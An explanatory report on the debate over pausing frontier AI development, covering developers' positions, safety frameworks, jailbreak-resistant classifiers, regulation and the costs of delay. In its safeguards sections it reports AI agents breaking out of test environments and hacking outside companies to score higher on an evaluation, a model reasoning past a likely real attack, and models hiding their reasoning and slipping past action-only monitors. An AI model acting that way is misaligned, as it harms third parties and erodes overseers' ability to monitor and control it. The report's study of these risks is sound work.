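# Safeguards or a pause: why some AI developers reject a moratorium, and the argument that competition makes slowing down costly

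## What is in dispute: pausing, slowing and building with safeguards

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and are known as frontier developers. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a one-sentence statement, printed in full in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three had joined a call two months earlier to stop training stronger models for six months.

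The dispute is about whether those two choices are compatible. The dangers include misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Since 2026 much of the worry has been about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

A *pause* is a temporary stop to training more capable models. It is unilateral if one developer or country stops regardless of what its rivals do, and mutual if all the leading ones stop at the same time. A *moratorium* is a pause imposed by a common rule, such as a law or treaty. *Pacing* means slowing, but not halting, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *Safeguards* are technical and organisational measures that make harm from a model less likely or less severe, and developers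 can build with them without pausing or pacing.

### Where a halt can fall

Making a frontier model takes months and a great deal of computing power. The company first trains the model on thousands of specialised chips, where it learns patterns from text, code and images. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test it for dangerous abilities and for signs of deception or disobedience. Finally, the company releases the model, often to its own employees first. Employees now use the model to help build the next one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May.

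Developers could halt at any of these stages. If they stop training, their existing models stay on sale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI unilaterally stopped training after a security breach involving its agents. Developers could also stop only when an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes this approach and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

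Governments have so far stepped in at the point of release. In June 2026 the United States froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). As a brake on capabilities this is weak if the developer can go on training, and can use the unreleased model in-house. The software developer Willison (2026) went after that last gap: the lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. (He does not want a slowdown himself. His point was that a company claiming to want one should accept this.)

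### How the proposals differ

Proposals for a pause differ in what they would stop, whom they would bind, how long the stop would last and what would end it, though people often treat "a pause" as one thing in public debate.

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that month. The same non-profit organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the statement's full text and defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2026, proposals began to come from inside the industry. Anthropic asked in June for the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and its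 chief executive asked for pacing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

| Proposal | What stops | Whom it binds | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, with a government moratorium if they do not act quickly | At least six months | No stated condition; labs write shared safety protocols in the meantime |
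| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No party named | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, slowed or paused | Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries | Temporary, no length given | Still to be agreed |
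| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | Frontier companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | He hopes to gain a year or two | Outside evaluators confirm that developers have taken adequate time over safety |

The 2023 letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. Its signatories wrote that they did not want a pause on "AI development in general", and they wanted research to continue on making existing systems safer and more accurate. The letter's weakness is that it does not settle what happens if the safety protocols are not ready after six months.

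The 2025 statement, by contrast, sets a clear condition for lifting the prohibition but no clear point at which it takes effect. Nobody had built a superintelligence, so a company could keep training stronger models until someone judged that its work had become prohibited, and the statement names no one to make that judgment. Its signatories interpret it differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first.

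Anthropic said a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who decides whether those conditions are met. None of the proposals in the table specifies all three. Anthropic itself made a loose conditional commitment, saying it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Two separate arguments

Opponents of a pause rely on two arguments. The *safeguards argument* is that a pause is unnecessary because developers and governments can reduce the risk through design, monitoring and regulation while building continues. The *competition argument* is that a pause by one party is useless or harmful because others continue and the less careful of them gain an advantage.

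The safeguards argument and the competition argument are independent, though people often treat them as one. If the safeguards argument is right, no pause is needed, even one that every developer in the world would join, and the behaviour of rivals hardly matters. If only the competition argument is right, a company has a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to refuse a mutual pause. Rejecting every kind of pause on competitive grounds requires the further premise that rivals cannot reach an agreement or cannot check that the others are keeping it.

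*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes whether a moratorium is desirable from whether it is feasible, and finds that most criticism of the 2025 statement concerns feasibility.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (mostly reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories took this pressure as a reason to build the means of slowing down together. They asked the US government to help create tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

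A person can also accept the safeguards argument without the competition argument. They might think that a leading company could stop for six months without losing much of its lead, but that there is no point in stopping because testing and product rules are enough.

### Who has held which view

Developers have opposed a pause on three grounds: that the risk is small, that it is large but manageable, or that a pause would be good but nobody can bring it about. Some have held more than one of these views, and several have changed their position.

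Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, thought the risk was small. They made their case on 7 April 2023 at an event titled *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023). In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun compared work on the safety of human-level AI to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist. He favoured regulating products but not research. Ng thought it implausible, for decades at least, that an AI could outsmart the billions of people who would not want it to harm them. He also said that asking labs to slow down was impractical because companies and countries were all trying to build the technology. In his newsletter that month, *AI startups face compute shortage*, he argued that six months would make little difference to a process lasting decades.

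Much of this argument relied on dangerous AI being far off, and it is now closer. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation, Axios reported. That is far short of outwitting humanity, which was Ng's subject, but it counts against LeCun's further claim that designers can simply give AI systems objectives that keep them obedient. Some still argue that the danger is overblown. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out in June that humans were still around three years after the first letter and that US unemployment was 4.3%. This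 is a fair reply to the more extreme predictions of 2023, but it does little to answer worries about systems not yet built.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took the risk seriously from the start and meant to manage it. In February 2023 he wrote that his company would "operate as if these risks are existential", and Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted the line when the pause letter came out. He complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In April 2023 he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time", according to The Decoder (2023), so for a while the company was not doing what the letter asked it to stop. The breach of 2026 changed his tone, and he said on a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios reported that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

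Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, signed the 2023 letter but said that June that he had not expected anyone to agree to it (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Mollman (2023) had reported in March that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit his company to it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a developer who would like a pause but thinks it is out of reach. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate one if every company and country joined, he replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. In another session there, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. By July he was proposing rules that would apply while development continued,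 with a US-led body testing all frontier models.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has changed his position the most. At Davos he said he would prefer a slower timetable, but that slowing down was impossible because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. In September 2026 he wrote that developers must slow down, though he still thought a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because of the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI, and because of the OpenAI breach.

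In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", and in the next sentence that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He supports pacing, which he says "does not mean halting model training". He opposes a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

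Only the first of those reasons is about rivals. The other two would hold even if China and every competing company agreed to stop, so his position goes further than "we would if they would". His company's statement in June that it would probably join a verified pause has a different emphasis, but the two are compatible, since a company can be willing to join an arrangement it does not want.

### Sequence of events

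- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes the six-month pause letter. The first 1,100 or so signatories include Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Fortune (2023) reports; the total later passes 31,000.
- 30 May 2023: Altman and other heads of AI companies sign the statement on extinction risk.
- 22 October 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence appears, a date that Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms.
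- January 2026: Hassabis and Amodei say at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic reveals that its unreleased Claude Mythos model can find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic becomes the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause.
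- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses the breach by its agents.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of the leading companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 4 September 2026: The legislators behind three state AI safety laws urge the companies to pace development together, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing, a Saturday release that Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes. Altman, Musk and Hassabis back him within two days. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman calls it fearmongering and says China has no plans to slow down, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.
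- November 2026: Amodei outlines a US law to pace frontier development. At the start of December it is still a proposal.

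## Reducing risk while building: how safeguards and rules are meant to work, and how well they do

The safeguards argument has four premises:

1. The size of the risk depends on how developers build and release AI systems.
2. Developers can detect dangerous abilities in time.
3. They can build safeguards that match those abilities, and test them.
4. Law can make careless developers do the same.

The first premise is central to Amodei's case. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI and is not fixed. The risk of someone using a model to make a biological weapon depends, he writes, on the safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Hardly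 anyone disputes this, but a supporter of a pause can agree that careful building is safer and still think that nobody yet knows how to be careful enough. Amodei's stronger claim is that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that claim needs the other three premises.

### From threshold to release

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first version of what is now the usual method. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

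The developer first sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four. One covers models that could significantly help people with ordinary technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could substitute for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design new weapons of these kinds. A third covers AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. The last covers automated research, especially research on AI itself.

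Some of these thresholds are easier to measure than others. Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

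Staff and outside experts then test the model. They ask it exam-style questions, set it practical tasks, and run trials to measure how much it helps people plan an attack. From 2024, Anthropic required evidence that a model was still well short of a threshold. Without that evidence, the model could trigger stronger protection even if no one had shown that it was dangerous.

If the model is close to the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some limit what the model will answer, and some limit who may use it. Others protect its *weights*, the trained numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere without any filters.

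The developer then judges how much risk remains, which Anthropic does in a report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, on eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch most other kinds of misalignment before they led to a catastrophe. The report gives evidence for each claim and lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

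The last step before release is deciding whether a model is safe enough to use and sell. At Anthropic, the people who run the business usually make this decision. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

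The method can in principle lead to a pause, since a developer that lacks the right safeguard is supposed to wait until it has one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own promise to wait.

### Biological weapons and the ASL-3 safeguards

The most complete public record of the method in use is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The threshold for these protections concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

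Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this line. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Because of these results, the company could not rule the danger out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

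Biosecurity experts told the company that making such a weapon takes weeks or months and often fails. A novice would need dozens of good answers. A single leaked answer therefore matters little, so the company focused on *universal jailbreaks*, ways of wording requests that get past a model's protections on question after question.

The main defence is a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that read what the user types and what Claude writes, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. To train them, staff described forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, and generated artificial examples of each. More powerful classifiers, too slow to run live, check conversations afterwards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. The company also pays up to $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black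 markets for other jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of the tests.

| What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|
| People who got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, in a public challenge | 339 |
| People who got past it on all eight | 4 |
| Time those four needed | 50 hours on average, 33 at least |
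| Disguised harmful biology requests that the release version blocked, out of about 10,000 | 99.7% |
| Requests from the company's own trial of attack planning that it blocked | 100% |
| Questions from two public test sets on hazardous biology that it blocked | 64.6% and 72.3% |
| Success rate of later attacks, before and after retraining on variations of earlier ones | 11% before, 0.53% after |

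The two lower block rates are less alarming than they look, because those public test sets leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. The results of the public challenge are harder to interpret. Averaged over the eight questions, Anthropic scored the answers from successful jailbreaks at about 4.8 points and those from a model without filters at about 7.0. The company takes this as evidence that even successful jailbreaks make the model less useful. But on one question the jailbreaks scored higher than the unfiltered model, and Anthropic concedes that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so the gap is probably smaller than the averages suggest. The challenge was also about chemical weapons and used an older set of classifiers. The classifiers in the released product were smaller and at first covered only biological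 weapons.

Fifty hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but not for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. The safeguards therefore depend a good deal on finding and closing jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days. It forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Retraining can also make the classifiers block more harmless questions. In one test, the share of harmless advanced biology questions they blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

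To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access must get a second person's approval. Because the weights are very large, limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems make theft slow and easy to notice. ASL-3 does not cover attacks by skilled or state-controlled insiders, or by government hackers who target the company specifically. That exclusion is defensible because the ASL-3 threshold concerns novices, and states have their own scientists.

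The company wrote that nobody could yet confidently quantify the remaining risk. It interpreted its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and judged that it had put them in place.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic had overlooked and later disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them had no adequate screening. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning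 misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in the real world, but says it now considers similar gaps more likely. In February, while the gap was still open, the company had rated the risk "very low". It has since corrected that rating to "low".

A block rate of 99.7% applies only to traffic that reaches the classifiers. Anthropic's tests in 2025 examined fairly thoroughly how hard the classifiers were to fool, but they could not have revealed that one of the company's own systems was running without them.

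Some evidence suggests that the stronger protections deter misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the most notable misuse it had stopped since the previous December, including biological misuse. In one case, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, a user had asked Claude for help in making a virus more harmful. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos, the newest and most capable classes of model. This may be because their safeguards are better, or because they were newer and fewer people had used them.

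Expert attackers are a different problem because dangerous and useful biology overlap. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can make a dangerous request look like ordinary research, and a filter strict enough to block every such request would also block a good deal of medical research.

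### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind do it

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biology without definite evidence that it met the threshold, much as Anthropic had done with a model of its own two months earlier.

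The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". Researchers run early-warning tests meant to alert them before a model reaches one, leaving time to prepare a response. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, as well as two dangers missing from OpenAI's tracked categories: harmful manipulation of people, and reasoning that could help a model undermine human control. Before release, staff must make a written case that the risk is acceptable.

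In practice, the companies' policies differ most on when safeguards must be in place. A company that checks only before release can train a dangerous model and use it internally with little protection, and by 2026 internal use had become a large part of the concern. OpenAI's "Critical" level addresses this risk for the most extreme models. DeepMind reviews large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, and Anthropic's risk reports cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar exception. Each of the three companies judges its own compliance.

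### What the law requires

Governments have turned parts of this method into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

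The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is the standard way for companies to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess the risks, report to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. That last condition is the closest any of these rules comes to a pause, though the developer again makes the judgment. However, the European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

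The United States has no such federal statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But the government froze Anthropic's strongest models that same month, and an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

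None of these measures requires anyone to stop training. At most they delay or reverse a release.

The American state laws are a weak way to make careless developers adopt the practices of careful ones. They mainly require a company to write down its own safety policy and follow it, so a company can comply by following a lax one. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law fully covers. Publicity may matter more than the fine, because breaking a published policy can embarrass a company.

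Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepts that disclosure is no longer enough. He defends the earlier approach by arguing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. He now wants rules modelled on those for aviation. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain size for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research), and the government could block the release of a model that failed. He worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. In the United States, the fourth premise depends for now mostly on the hope that Congress will pass laws it has not yet passed.

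### Can developers detect danger in time?

When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. It could not make a strong case for high risk because passing such tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

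When Anthropic cannot tell whether a model needs stronger safeguards, it assumes the model does and applies them. This works well enough when the safeguards are affordable, as those for ASL-3 were, but less well when they are very expensive or do not exist, because a company then has a reason to decide that its model does not need them yet. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for changing the policy.

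Companies can also change their own thresholds. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that the company's models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it made the change to track the real danger better. It may well be right, since a lack of expertise is probably what holds back a well-funded weapons programme. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a new threshold is more accurate or just more convenient for the company.

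Automated research has been the hardest threshold to judge. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this threshold. By August, Anthropic's clearest tests no longer measured improvements because its models already scored near the top. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

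On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Five days later, the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

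The warning came before any catastrophe, but after months in which Anthropic and its reviewer could not settle whether the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic has few finished safeguards to apply at this threshold. Its plans include ambitious security research and complete records of its internal AI development, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

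### Do the safeguards hold as models improve?

Developers themselves say that they cannot currently secure their models against the most capable attackers. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of protection for model weights. The highest, SL5, should stop the most capable state hackers even when the theft is a top priority for them. Anthropic quotes RAND's finding that this is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. For models that could automate research or help to design new weapons, the company recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the level below, SL4, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. It argues that such protection takes collective action and government support. That is reasonable, but until the protection exists, the most determined attackers may be able to steal a model that has already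 crossed a capability threshold.

The evidence on misalignment is more troubling, because safeguards have contributed little to the good result so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's October verdict on Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

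The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing. The finding is still central to the safeguards argument. If risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve at least as fast.

Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" in August, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. It had also asked an instance of Claude to check the draft against internal records. According to The Next Web, the review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and included an objection that the company had cut an especially informative incident. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Claude models, but its objection is consistent with METR's.

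A series of incidents during security tests changed the rating. In the best known, the OpenAI breach of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, and the barrier meant to contain them had failed.

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest case had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The first search had also missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports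 that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts followed and found nothing else as serious.

In all four cases the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but by mistake it did have access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

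Anthropic replied in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blaming poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The Office of Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of one case, in which Mythos 5 recognised that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was still in a simulation. The company points out that the models were running without the cyber safeguards that protect its released products. This is a fair defence of the products, since it makes the incidents evidence about training and monitoring rather than about those safeguards. But Anthropic had described both faults in earlier publications and had not fixed them, and it looked for incidents only after a competitor had reported one.

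Monitoring may also be getting harder. Developers rely heavily on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write as they work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and are better at controlling what that reasoning shows when testers ask them to. In trials where testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace readable reasoning.

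Amodei's main answer to such doubts is to have outsiders check companies' work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access much like an employee's, and he wants the law to require the same of other companies. This should reduce the problem of companies evaluating themselves, and METR's November assessment, which drew on a great deal of private data, is an early sign that it can. However, embedded evaluators will still depend on much the same tests and monitors as the company's staff.

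## What extra time would buy, and what delay would cost

If every frontier developer in the world stopped training stronger models on the same day, none would fall behind a rival, so the competition argument would no longer apply. Critics would still object that researchers might have nothing useful to do with the time, that progress might leap ahead as soon as the pause ended, that people would die waiting for cures, and that a world that lingers at a dangerous stage may be worse off than one that moves through it quickly.

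### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei rejected the 2023 pause by asking what anyone would do with the extra time. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Researchers therefore had almost no examples of those behaviours to study. He compares studying them in those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

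Amodei thinks current models have changed this. When a model cheats, researchers can look for the cause in its training, change the training and see whether the cheating stops. He calls the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He also thinks time is short. After the OpenAI breach, he worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

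The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds the same idea into a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress while researchers can study only weaker forerunners of the real system. Once the real system exists, they can probe it directly and use it to speed up their work, which gives them a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slows as the easier problems run out. On these assumptions, a one-month pause improves safety most just after a developer has built a dangerous system and before putting it into wide use. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

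Supporters of an early pause can reply that they wanted more than alignment experiments. The 2023 letter also asked for shared safety protocols, which developers could have started writing without a stronger model to test. Legislation takes time too. California's law took effect almost three years after the letter, and Amodei himself says the public needs more time to deliberate. A six-month pause in 2023 might have helped legislators a little. It would have helped alignment researchers less, because it would have delayed models like those of 2026 without giving anyone more time to work with them.

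A better reply is that the ideal moment for a late pause may be easy to miss. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan works through a scenario, taken largely from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI progresses from being able to automate machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about three, and three quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. Gan says these figures are assumptions. But if progress speeds up in anything like this way, a government that needs six months to arrange a pause must begin before the most informative models exist. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but less so for stopping early.

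### Whether progress would jump when the pause ended

A pause on training does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas. Both could accumulate into what is usually called an *overhang*, which developers could use all at once when the pause ended.

According to Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year. If a one-year ban covered only large training runs, the first run after the ban could have nine times the effective computing power of the last run before it. Without the ban, developers would have reached that level through several intermediate models, and they and everyone else would have had some practice living with each. If algorithm research also stopped, the jump would be threefold, and if the stock of chips stayed fixed as well, there would be no jump.

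Gan's equations show how much of a pause the overhang would cancel. They assume that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of research, and that stronger models make research faster. For a 12-month pause, the equations give the following results.

| Pause | Months from start to finish | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
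| None | 18 | – |
| 12 months at the start, chips keep arriving | 23.2 | 5.2 months |
| 12 months at the halfway point, chips keep arriving | 28.6 | 10.6 months |
| 12 months at any point, stock of chips frozen | 30 | 12 months |

The early pause delays the finish by less than half its length, because the extra chips speed up all the remaining work. The later pause delays it by most of its length, but the last and most dangerous stretch then takes about a month and a half instead of three. A slowdown has the same problem. Gan finds that halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.1 months.

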